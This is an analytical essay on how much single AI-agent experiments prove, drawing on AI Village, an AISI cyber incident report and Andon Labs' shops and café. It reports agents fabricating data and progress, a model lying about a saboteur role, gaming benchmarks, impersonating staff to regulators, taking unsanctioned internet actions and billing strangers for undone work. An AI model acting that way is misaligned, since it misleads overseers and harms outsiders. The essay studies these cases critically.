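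The agents' recorded reasoning gives some evidence of whether they intended to deceive anyone. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers for the game, the only reason in its chain of thought was that growth figures would demonstrate relevance. By November 2025, the team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had not noticed any agent state an intention to lie and then do so. The organisers later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. Tekofsky reports 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did, for instance by giving a fake web address or reporting an action it had not taken.

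These cases make up about one summary in 1,700. Some may date from the last weeks of the year, but the people who knew the Village best had probably missed others while watching it. The figure doesn't measure how often agents report falsely, because an agent can do that without stating any intention, as the emails show.

An agent's memory can hide the origin of a false report. When o3 could not find some data, it often made up a plausible placeholder and wrote it in its notes. After it had shortened those notes a few times, a viewer reading them could not have told that the entry was invented, and o3 went on to use it as fact.

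In 2026, another agent's false reports also appeared in its log. DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and it scored its own progress. It set out to do this partly by posting technical comments on GitHub. The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026), an article from a news site run by AI models, checks the agent's claims against its logs and GitHub's public pages. On 17 September, the score rose from 35 to 98.2 in under four hours, although the logs contain no reply from anyone outside in that period. The agent had counted seven comments toward its score that two other accounts had written earlier. The day before, one of its scripts had printed a line announcing a post without contacting GitHub.

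Because an AI wrote the article about this unreliable agent, its claims need some checking. The agent's page on the Village's site, AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, confirms the main points. The agent reported seven technical comments and a reply from a maintainer, but Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that nothing had been posted, and the score fell from 98 to about 30. An AI model also wrote this summary, and it doesn't quite agree with the article. The logs contain links to three comments, none of which now work, and The Stochastic Parrot does not establish who removed them or why. Some comments may have been posted and later disappeared.

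Either way, the case shows that even a complete log can contain false statements written by the agent, because whatever the agent's script prints goes into the log. Someone had to check GitHub to find out whether the agent had commented there.

Logs are still much better than results alone, because they can reveal shortcuts that nobody could spot from an agent's answer. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) presents an automated analysis of 2,184 agent runs on benchmarks. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the answer on the benchmark's own page. In another, DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a paper's results, failed to process a file, and answered with a value it had typed in.

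Outsiders can occasionally see more than the agents do. Kozobarich describes a game in which agents secretly rolled a virtual die to decide who would be a saboteur that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. By the end of the day, the group no longer trusted its own records, although a human viewer could check what Sonnet 4.5 had said by scrolling up in the chat.

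### Agents as characters

By November 2026, the menu on the Village's site listed 62 agents, including retired ones. Viewers need some way to tell them apart, and AI Digest gives them personalities and life stories. AI Digest's page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* puts activity counts, such as 358,414 computer actions, next to an AI-written biography of an agent devoted to chronicling its own obstacles. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025) presents o3 as the agent that made up a phone, a budget and some sales, and Claude Opus 4 as its own "hype man". The agents also describe themselves. On a worksheet from its first day, DeepSeek-V3.2 introduced itself as "a curious consciousness woven from code", a description that gave no indication of its outreach scores.

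A description of a model's character can be a useful summary of its past behavior. Someone who has read that Claude Opus 4 inflates its results twofold or more will look more carefully at its next announcement. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026), a guest post by two unaffiliated observers, describes the Village as valuable because it lets anyone study a model's personality over a long period. Some traits do seem to distinguish the models. When the organisers compared how often different agents invented placeholder data and then lost track of the fact that it was fake, o3 stood out.

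However, the Village normally runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory. Tekofsky acknowledges that this makes it impossible to separate a model's traits from habits that one copy has picked up. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly recorded its own misclicks as system faults. Reading those notes at the start of later sessions primed it to treat the next misclick as a system fault too. A fresh copy might have behaved quite differently, so "Gemini gives up easily" may partly describe the effect of one copy's notes.

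Stories about an agent's feelings make it harder to see what went wrong. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help from a "trapped AI", though it was only misclicking. The organisers fixed its computer and talked to it until it seemed better. A year later it wrote a manifesto about an adversary inside its system. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026) recounts how the organisers asked the other agents to help, and describes the whole affair in terms of mental health. That framing makes the story more engaging, but readers learn less from thinking that Gemini had a breakdown than from knowing about the misclicks and the notes.

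Kokotajlo finds the agents adorable and expects many viewers to feel the same. He worries that some will therefore conclude that it is fine to make such systems far more powerful and put them in charge, but he still thinks the benefits of public awareness are worth that risk. He cites Tekofsky, who says that people with no particular interest in AI mostly respond that the Village finally makes it feel real. That is encouraging if they would otherwise ignore the subject, though AI can also feel real to people who misunderstand how it works.

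The organisers sometimes investigate a strange story before they retell it. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes a long list in Gemini 3.1's memory of discussion threads that it had to avoid, to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". AI Digest checked an earlier version of the memory and found that Gemini had noticed agents talking to themselves in circles on a social network for AI agents, and had sensibly marked those threads to skip. The alarming explanation, which suggests that Gemini had lost touch with reality, appeared only when it rewrote its notes to shorten them. Anyone who read only the later version would have seen exactly what was in the agent's memory and still misunderstood why it was avoiding the threads.

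## Representativeness: what one run can stand for

A reader who works out why Gemini was avoiding those threads knows only what one copy of one model did with one set of notes. Other agents may behave quite differently. A run is representative to the extent that it resembles the wider class of agents, tasks and settings that a claim covers, so it can be representative for one claim and not for another.

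Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 hours in Mt. Moon are good evidence of how well that model, with that scaffold, handles caves in a Pokémon game, because the game's caves are much alike. They are weaker evidence of how well it would book a holiday, and weaker still that language models cannot plan, because that claim also covers models that nobody had built yet.

A run may differ from the cases a claim covers because its model is older, its scaffold is worse, or its agent lacks a tool that most agents have. Binksmith explains that DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so in the Village it works through text commands and sometimes has to ask another agent to click on something. If it designs an ugly poster, that is poor evidence of how well agents that can see images design posters.

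The people around the agent may be unusually helpful or unusually keen to trick it, and the task may be easier or harder than most. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model with the same instructions may take a different first step, and small differences can grow over a long run. Finally, whoever reports the run chooses which moments to show.

Repeating a run reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. If Anthropic had sent Claude 3.7 Sonnet into Mt. Moon a hundred times, it would have learned precisely how that model does in Mt. Moon, but nothing more about how it does with holidays. Applying the result to holidays requires an argument that the two tasks are alike in the ways that matter. Most public agent experiments also have so few runs that chance alone leaves a great deal of uncertainty.

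### The arithmetic of a single run

Suppose an agent tries a task once and succeeds, as the agent in CRUX #1 did when it got its app into Apple's store. How often would it succeed if it kept trying under the same conditions? If its true success rate were only 5%, a single attempt would still succeed one time in 20. By the usual convention, we rule out a rate at 95% confidence only if it would make the observed result rarer than that. One success in one run therefore rules out success rates below 5%, and no others. (This is a one-sided limit. The more common two-sided interval goes down to 2.5%.)

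One success is still some evidence, because it is 16 times as likely if the true success rate is 80% as if it is 5%. Someone who began by thinking every rate equally likely should now put the chance of a second success at two in three. But this assumes that we would have heard about the run even if it had failed. If 20 teams each try something that works 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and a team that succeeds is the most likely to write about it.

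It takes many runs to establish that an agent is reliable. After ten successes in ten runs, the agent's true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. An agent would need 59 successes in a row before we could say with the same confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to a failure that nobody has seen. If the failure has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record:

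*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An agent that has handled 300 orders without overcharging anyone may still overcharge up to one customer in a hundred. With few runs the approximation is a little too high. For ten clean runs it gives 30%, when the exact limit is 26%, but either limit allows frequent failures. After a single clean run, the failure rate could be as high as 95%.

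These limits also hold only if somebody would have noticed the failure. Tekofsky reported early on that the Village's organisers had not seen an agent state an intention to lie and then do so. If the 16 models had run for 100 hours each, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate below about one in 530 agent-hours. But if the organisers would have caught only one such lie in ten, the limit is ten times higher, or about one in 53. The organisers later searched the agents' reasoning and found cases of this kind, so they were probably right not to conclude much from having seen none.

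### What a highlights page selects

Long runs with many agents have the opposite problem, because rare events become likely. At the size Kozobarich describes, the Village's 27 agents produce 1,080 agent-hours in a five-day week. Suppose a particular oddity, such as an agent deciding that an adversary is hiding in its computer, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any agent-hour. The chance that it happens at least once in the week is 1 − 0.999^1080, or about 66%. Over four weeks, the chance is about 99%.

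At the start, the Village ran for only 40 agent-hours a week, so the same oddity would have had a 4% chance of appearing in any given week. Viewers could have expected to see it about twice a year in the early Village and about once a week in the larger one, even though no individual agent had become odder. Someone who saw only the project's funniest moments could easily conclude that agents were getting stranger.

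The person who compiles the highlights can also choose from many kinds of oddity. If there are 20 kinds, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per agent-hour, the Village should produce about 22 odd episodes a week, so an editor would always have something to publish. AI Digest's highlights post for July 2026 is subtitled "The best threads of the month", which is fine as long as nobody mistakes the best threads for typical ones.

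A highlights page is almost useless for estimating how common something is. Suppose a reader wants to know whether an oddity happens once in 100 agent-hours or once in 1,000. At either rate, it is nearly certain to happen at least once in a month, so finding it among the month's highlights doesn't help. Seeing it in one agent-hour chosen at random would be ten times as likely at the higher rate. Most random hours are dull, but 300 of them would contain about three examples at the higher rate and probably none at the lower one, and software can search the logs for examples much faster than a person can.

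This arithmetic treats each agent-hour as independent, which is not quite right for agents that read the same chat and reuse their own notes, because their mistakes tend to cluster. At the same average rate, clustering means more weeks without the oddity and several cases in the weeks that have it. For example, many of the false claims in the Claude agents' emails about Heifer International came from one misreading by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting each email as a separate observation would overstate the number of independent mistakes.

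### A test with 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a count of bad behavior along with the number of runs in which it could have occurred. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, targeting or using things outside that network. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive real people. AISI found no resulting harm.

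On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and traced it to one agent. They then searched the full set of runs, with automated scans and by hand, for anything similar. The search let them estimate a rate of 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%, rather than report only one agent's behaviour.

But 8% is an average over seven models, and AISI did not test them equally. AISI traced two of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It traced the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which must therefore account for the other nine affected runs.

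| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | under 1% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 14% |

No single model in the table has a rate near 8%. If AISI had divided the runs equally among the seven models, and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3%. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the figure would have been 21%. The 8% depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the rate at which "AI agents" do this.

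The absence of incidents in the other five models' 44 runs also needs careful interpretation. If AISI split those runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without incident about one time in eight, so one of the five might misbehave just as often.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had used something another company's agent had left exposed online, so it is hard to know what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done if no other agent had been there first. AISI says most of the 19 actions arose from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The intervals in the table assume independent runs, so they understate the true uncertainty.

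Even a perfect estimate would apply only to these test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents what they were allowed to do online. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some other runs too. AISI says it "cannot yet say how likely" such behavior is in other contexts.

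AISI regularly tests models' cyberattack abilities, and it published this count because something had gone wrong. The 122 runs come from one evaluation, and a fuller denominator would include the evaluations in which nothing went wrong. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed, and the findings could raise or lower the rate.

The press did report the number of runs. Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) opens with the agent that created fake identities and reports the 122 runs in its sixth paragraph. It attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's agent and two to OpenAI's but does not give the number of runs for each, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 was worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or AISI had tested it much more. The two had fairly similar numbers of runs, so the comparison is reasonably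 sound, apart from the problem of agents influencing each other.

### The Village's two fundraisers

AI Digest has twice asked the Village's agents to raise money for charity, which is about as close as the project comes to repeating a run. In spring 2025, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or $1,984 in total. Around the Village's first anniversary in 2026, newer agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders. The total fell by about three-quarters, but that is not good evidence that the agents became less capable.

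AI Digest doesn't believe this. Its account of the second round, *More capable AI, less money raised*, describes the newer agents as far more capable and attributes the drop mainly to fewer people being excited enough to follow along. People watching the agents had been the main source of donations in 2025. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* reported the same about the first week, when the agents collected $257. An AI-run fundraiser was also a novelty in 2025, but by 2026 many people were using agents at work.

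The amount a fundraiser raises is the number of people who see the appeal, multiplied by the share who give and by the average gift. A skilled fundraiser can improve all three, but in the Village the audience also depends on how novel the project seems and how much publicity it gets. To separate ability from attention, we would need to know how many people saw each appeal.

AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, an AI-written summary of the campaign's last weeks, puts the number of donors in the second round at 17, which makes the average gift $30. One additional gift of $1,500 would have reversed the headline result.

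The donors also seem to have been fond of the agents. On *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), the campaign's donation page, one calls them "precious", another wrote them a poem, and a third says that anything that thinks is a brother. The agents would probably not have received these gifts if they had been equally skilled but less charming, or if the donors had never heard of the Village.

Nearly everything else changed between the rounds. By 2026 the agents no longer had viewers' help in the chat, and they needed permission to contact strangers. According to the summary, a new tool for requesting this permission lost every request on the first day covered. Even the 2025 total came from a changing group of agents. Tekofsky recounts that the organisers replaced GPT-4o on day 12, o1 on day 13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on day 23, leaving Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the only agent to stay throughout.

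The agents of 2026 had the wrong target for much of the campaign. They had found a figure of $232 on a page about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and mistaken it for the previous year's full total. They were celebrating having beaten it when one of the organisers corrected them.

Besides lacking attention, the agents used poor judgment. Kozobarich found that they put more effort into proving that donations were safe than into reaching possible donors, even allowing for the rules on outreach. According to AI Digest, they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, so it was hardly addressing a new audience. These choices probably lost them some money, but the total doesn't show how much.

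AI Digest calls the Village a field experiment and notes that the world's first agent-run fundraiser has already happened and can't be repeated. The organisers could still have made a fairer comparison during the 2026 campaign. They often split the agents into two rooms, one for the most capable models and one for the rest, and during that campaign the second room was playing a role-playing game. They could instead have given both rooms the same charity and randomly sent each visitor to the site to one of two donation pages. The novelty would have faded equally for both groups, so a difference in donations would have been better evidence of ability.

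### When one case is enough

People who run such experiments can reply that they never meant to measure a rate. Tekofsky presents the Village's results as existence proofs, which don't need a representative sample. The Village's event drew 23 people to a park, which shows that AI agents can get a group of people to turn up, even though the organisers were hoping for this and it happened only once.

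A single run can refute a claim that something is impossible or never happens, including a claim that an agent never fails in a particular way. If a company promises that its agent will never contact a customer without permission, one email sent without permission breaks that promise. AISI uses the same reasoning when it describes the behavior in its test as "possible, sustained, and new" and says that this alone warrants attention.

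However, a run proves only that agents can do something under the conditions in which they did it. The agents who organised the event had human help, so their success refutes only the claim that agents can't organise one with help. The first fundraiser proves that agents with a curious audience in their chat can raise about $2,000, but not that they could do so for a charity whose supporters have no interest in AI.

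An existence proof is not enough to support claims about frequency, such as that agents usually succeed, that a fault is becoming more common, or that one model is safer than another. Frequency also determines what happens once many agents are in use. A fault with a 1 in 100,000 chance per agent-hour has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a given week at the Village, even at its larger size. A company running 10,000 agents around the clock would see it more than twice a day. If the fault were a thousand times rarer, the company would see it about once a year, but a single example from the Village would look the same at either rate.

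People can sometimes act sensibly without knowing how often a failure occurs. AISI began restricting internet access in its cyber tests and adding live monitoring before it knew how often agents would misbehave elsewhere. Those precautions are a fairly small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But a business deciding whether to replace a human bookkeeper with an agent needs to know which of the two makes more mistakes.

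## A test case: the shops and café run by AI agents

Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of shops since early 2025. Nobody ran a human-managed shop alongside any of them, so the series can't show whether an agent or a person makes more mistakes. It does show how results varied as the organisers changed the model, tools, customers and setting, though they usually changed several at once.

### The office shop

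In its first phase, the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost money through ordinary retail mistakes. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to a large purchase of these cubes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

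The customers were unusual in that they began trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to supply sensitive items or instructions for making harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant discounts. If so, an agent with the same training might also be too generous in other jobs that involve haggling but do well in jobs that don't.

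On 31 March 2025, the agent invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee there pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team, then identified the date as April Fool's Day. In its notes, it recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security told it the episode was a joke. After that, it stopped claiming to be human.

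Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, and says it would not predict an economy full of such crises from one example. It acknowledges that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive. The agent had been told it was using email when it was using Slack, a workplace chat service, and the wholesalers it wrote to were Andon Labs staff. Using staff as wholesalers limits what anyone can conclude about the agent's purchasing, because a real wholesaler may be out of stock or ignore an email from an unknown customer, and has no interest in keeping the experiment going.

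In the second phase, the shop did much better. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent software for keeping customer records, a browser for comparing prices, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. By December 2025, the business rarely had a week with a negative profit margin.

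The newer models may explain some of the improvement, but an agent that can see what it paid for a cube is less likely to sell it at a loss, whichever model it uses. Anthropic thinks making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most effective changes. The agent's customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Separating these causes would have required running the old model with the new software for a few weeks, or the new model with the old software.

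Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but this probably didn't help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In a rousing message about a $15,000 revenue target, Cash misstated the amount still to be earned by about $64.

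People also kept stepping in to help the agents. Cash and Claudius were ready to lock in a price for a large quantity of January onions until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It still couldn't pay for stock by itself, so a human had to approve every purchase. The profitable weeks are therefore evidence about a shop run with attentive human backup. A cautious business might well use an agent that way, but the results don't show that the agent could have managed alone.

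### The newsroom trial

Once Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking the agent, the company gave it to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Reporters tried the setups from both phases and tried to get free items. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt after the reporters "systematically manipulated the bot" into giving away its entire inventory.

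The main change was the customers. The arrangement had begun to make money when it served colleagues who were bored with haggling, but it failed when it served reporters who were determined to break it. Anthropic wanted an adversarial test that it didn't control, and this was a good one. A shop that anyone can message will eventually get a customer like those reporters, and one might be enough to empty it.

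The trial is much weaker evidence about ordinary trading. Few people would work that hard for a free bag of crisps, whereas the reporters presumably had a better story if they succeeded.

### The San Francisco shop

Andon Market moved the agent to a public street, where it had to deal with real suppliers and employees. It also ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit.

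By late April 2026, the shop had about $15,000 of inventory and had made about $2,000 in sales. Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. Even at the illegal $10 an hour that Claudius had offered its security guard, two people working 40 hours a week would cost $2,400 in three weeks, so the shop's sales didn't cover its wages, even before rent.

Many new shops lose money in their first month, so the April loss is less damning than it sounds. A post in the agent's name, *On Running a Real Business*, reported after 13 days that revenue was growing and the shop had a book club, but added that novelty brings people in only once. In August, Stan reported that the shop still hadn't made a profit. According to Slashdot's headline about a September visit by the news site SFGate, the shop had no customers and nothing useful to sell. One visit can't show how busy the shop is on other days,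 but five months without a profit is more informative than the April loss alone.

In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had given warnings and arranged extra training for months, but had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans at the company reviewed and carried out.

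*首个被AI老板开除的人类员工是谁？* (艺态研判, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal Sina, described this as the first known case in which a language model acting as a manager independently dismissed someone. "Independently" is hard to defend if Stan's account is right. Luna might never have acted if Andon Labs hadn't asked it two rather leading questions. Barmann, who is generally sceptical of the shop, also suspects that the humans led Luna to the decision.

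The lesson also depends on which remark by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs a reporter used. Stan quotes his view that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and reports that he rejected the idea that the agent had been more ruthless. Barmann quotes his worry that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless, which might lead to a future people don't want. These views are consistent, since the first is about Luna and the second is about later models. But the dismissal doesn't support his worry about later models, because Luna was, if anything, too patient with the worker. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview.

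### The café, booming and failing

The Stockholm café differs from the boutique in both the company that made its model and the type of business. Mona, the café's agent, runs on Google's Gemini and sells food under Swedish rules. If the café does worse than the boutique, that would be very weak evidence that Gemini is a worse manager than Claude, because Mona has to sell sandwiches before they go stale, a problem the boutique doesn't have with candles.

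In May 2026, two outlets reached opposite conclusions about how the café was doing. On 12 May, Landymore wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) that the agent was "inexorably driving it out of business". Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

Their figures are consistent. Landymore used an Associated Press report that the café had taken in $5,700 since mid-April and used more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. PYMNTS, drawing on a 4 May post by Andon Labs, reported that the café had "earned" 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. This was revenue, though a reader could easily take "earned" to mean profit.

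Revenue alone can't show that a business boomed, because a boom also implies growth and a newly opened café has no earlier sales to compare with. Two unusual deals brought in part of the money. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If Andon Labs counted both deals as revenue, together they made up more than a quarter of the total. The café also still had to honour the vouchers.

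Landymore's headline has better support, but his explanation for the losses is doubtful. He says needless supplies used up more than three-quarters of the budget, and gives examples such as 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and some canned tomatoes. These probably cost far less than $16,000. PYMNTS mentions that one of Mona's first tasks was to meet a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. If that came out of the budget, it accounts for about four-fifths of the missing money, and the café may eventually get it back. Landymore does mention that Andon Labs hoped the losses were due to setup costs.

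Even the size of the loss is uncertain. Daily Sabah reports that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. If the café's takings went back into that balance, the café had spent about $22,000 and lost $16,000. If Andon Labs counted the takings separately, the café had spent $16,000 and lost about $10,000.

If the café had kept losing $16,000 every few weeks, it would have used up its last $5,000 before June. It was still open in November, so either most of the early spending was one-time or Andon Labs put in more money.

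But in November, Tuutti reports, the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days Mona's token costs (the fees for running the model) match or exceed the revenue. In its first two weeks, the café averaged about $330 a day. Ten sales would have to average $33 each to match that, so revenue has almost certainly fallen a long way. Landymore's prediction now looks more accurate than PYMNTS's headline, although the lack of customers seems a more serious problem than the gloves.

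A reader who relied on InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) could have missed this decline. On 3 November, this Ukrainian report on the café still presented the sales and budget figures from May as current.

The two May articles also differ in which mistakes they report. Landymore concentrates on the strange orders, as does PC Gamer, which adds that Mona often messaged baristas outside their working hours. PYMNTS, under its cheerful headline, reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, which the gloomier May article does not mention. The impersonation seems much more worrying than the strange orders, because an agent that does this could get other people into legal trouble.

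Landymore also treats the office shop's purchase of tungsten cubes as absurd, but stocking them was reasonable because customers wanted them. The mistake was to sell them below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic's merchandise agent made a profit on some types of cube.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026, Andon Labs published its first results from several real businesses per model. In this test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three recent models each thought up and ran five online businesses, such as a translation service and a shop for printed funeral programmes, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000 and had no human help. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales and had to offer easy refunds.

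| Model | Businesses | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit. GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything because it had spent only about $65 per business on advertising. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. Ranking by sales would put Claude first, but eight of its 11 sales came from two of its businesses, and it lost more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra.

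Because the test included 15 businesses, the losses are less likely to be due to one unlucky idea. But the businesses launched on a Monday and the test ended that Thursday, and a person's new online shop would rarely be in profit that soon either. The result shows that these models can't reliably make money quickly under these rules, but it doesn't show how they would do over a year.

Similar models do make money in Andon Labs' simulation. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs per model, each starting with $500 and lasting one simulated year. GPT-6 Astra's final balance averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol's $14,428. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the real businesses, because the models and the time allowed differ. A real business also has to find customers, which the simulation generates from the first day. An agent may be good at setting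 prices and ordering stock and still have nobody to sell to, which is roughly the café's situation.

### Publicity and consent

Barmann calls the San Francisco shop, Andon Market, a stunt, though he grants that it may also be a preview of how ordinary businesses will use agents. An archived version of the shop's home page displays its appearance on the front page of the *New York Times* and lists coverage by other news organisations, as most boutiques would if they had such coverage.

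Andon Labs has more to gain from publicity than most shops do. According to Sources, its main business is testing models for AI companies before release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used one of its benchmark results to mock Anthropic. It also owns Pion, the platform for autonomous companies on which it ran the 15 businesses.

The organisers say they want to find the problems before AI employers are common. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, Hanna Petersson, who works on the technical side at Andon Labs, says the company wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. This could be sincere even if the company also welcomes the publicity. Andon Labs has published plenty of failures, which counts somewhat in its favour. It would count for more if failures were simply bad for business, but an agent that loses money, while a poor advertisement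 for Pion, also helps show why agents need testing.

The objection about consent seems stronger to me. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that experiments are unethical when they take time from people who never agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send it back. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it made a mistake with an order. Willison wants a human to review any action that affects outsiders.

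Customers have less to complain about. Business Today reports that most of them don't notice the AI manager. But Nova News describes a large screen in the café that explains the experiment and shows the revenue and balance. Customers can also pick up a phone and talk to Mona.

Andon Labs has a good answer to concerns about its employees in San Francisco. Fortune reports that the company itself employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, though the company adds "for now." These protections don't help people outside the company who are affected by the experiments, such as a wholesaler or a police officer.

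InternetUA quotes an academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asking who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards already has an entry on the café, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026). The entry gives critics little support, because an AI wrote it and it contradicts itself. It states that no direct harm has occurred, but then that the system has directly led to violations of labour rights.

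Another company's experiment shows how much worse this could get. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and spammed them. None of the seven earned anything. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, but by then the agents had bothered a lot of people.

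Each step towards realism in the Andon Labs series also removed some protection for outsiders. In the first office shop, the agent couldn't email anyone outside. In the second phase, it couldn't buy anything without a human, but Luna had a corporate card. If organisers are worried that reviewing every message would spoil the experiment, they could let the agent write the email, record it and then hold it back. They would still learn that the agent was willing to send it, and would lose only what happened next, which depends on the stranger's cooperation. The December test, which banned unsolicited sales messages, shows that Andon Labs can run real businesses with at least some of these protections.

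### The missing human manager

Some of the failures were clearly the agents' own. When Mona kept reordering supplies, Hanna Petersson attributed this to earlier orders dropping out of its context window. A human manager can forget an order too, but would probably notice the 3,000 gloves already on the shelf. PYMNTS reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. Luna's lost attendance policy is the same kind of failure, and better notes might fix both.

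Other problems are common to small shops. Employees turn up late, customers visit once out of curiosity and don't return, and Stockholm has plenty of other cafés. Andon Labs also made some of the most important decisions itself. It signed the San Francisco lease, and in Stockholm it handed over the lease and starting capital after the premises had been found. Even a very good manager might struggle to make money in a poor location.

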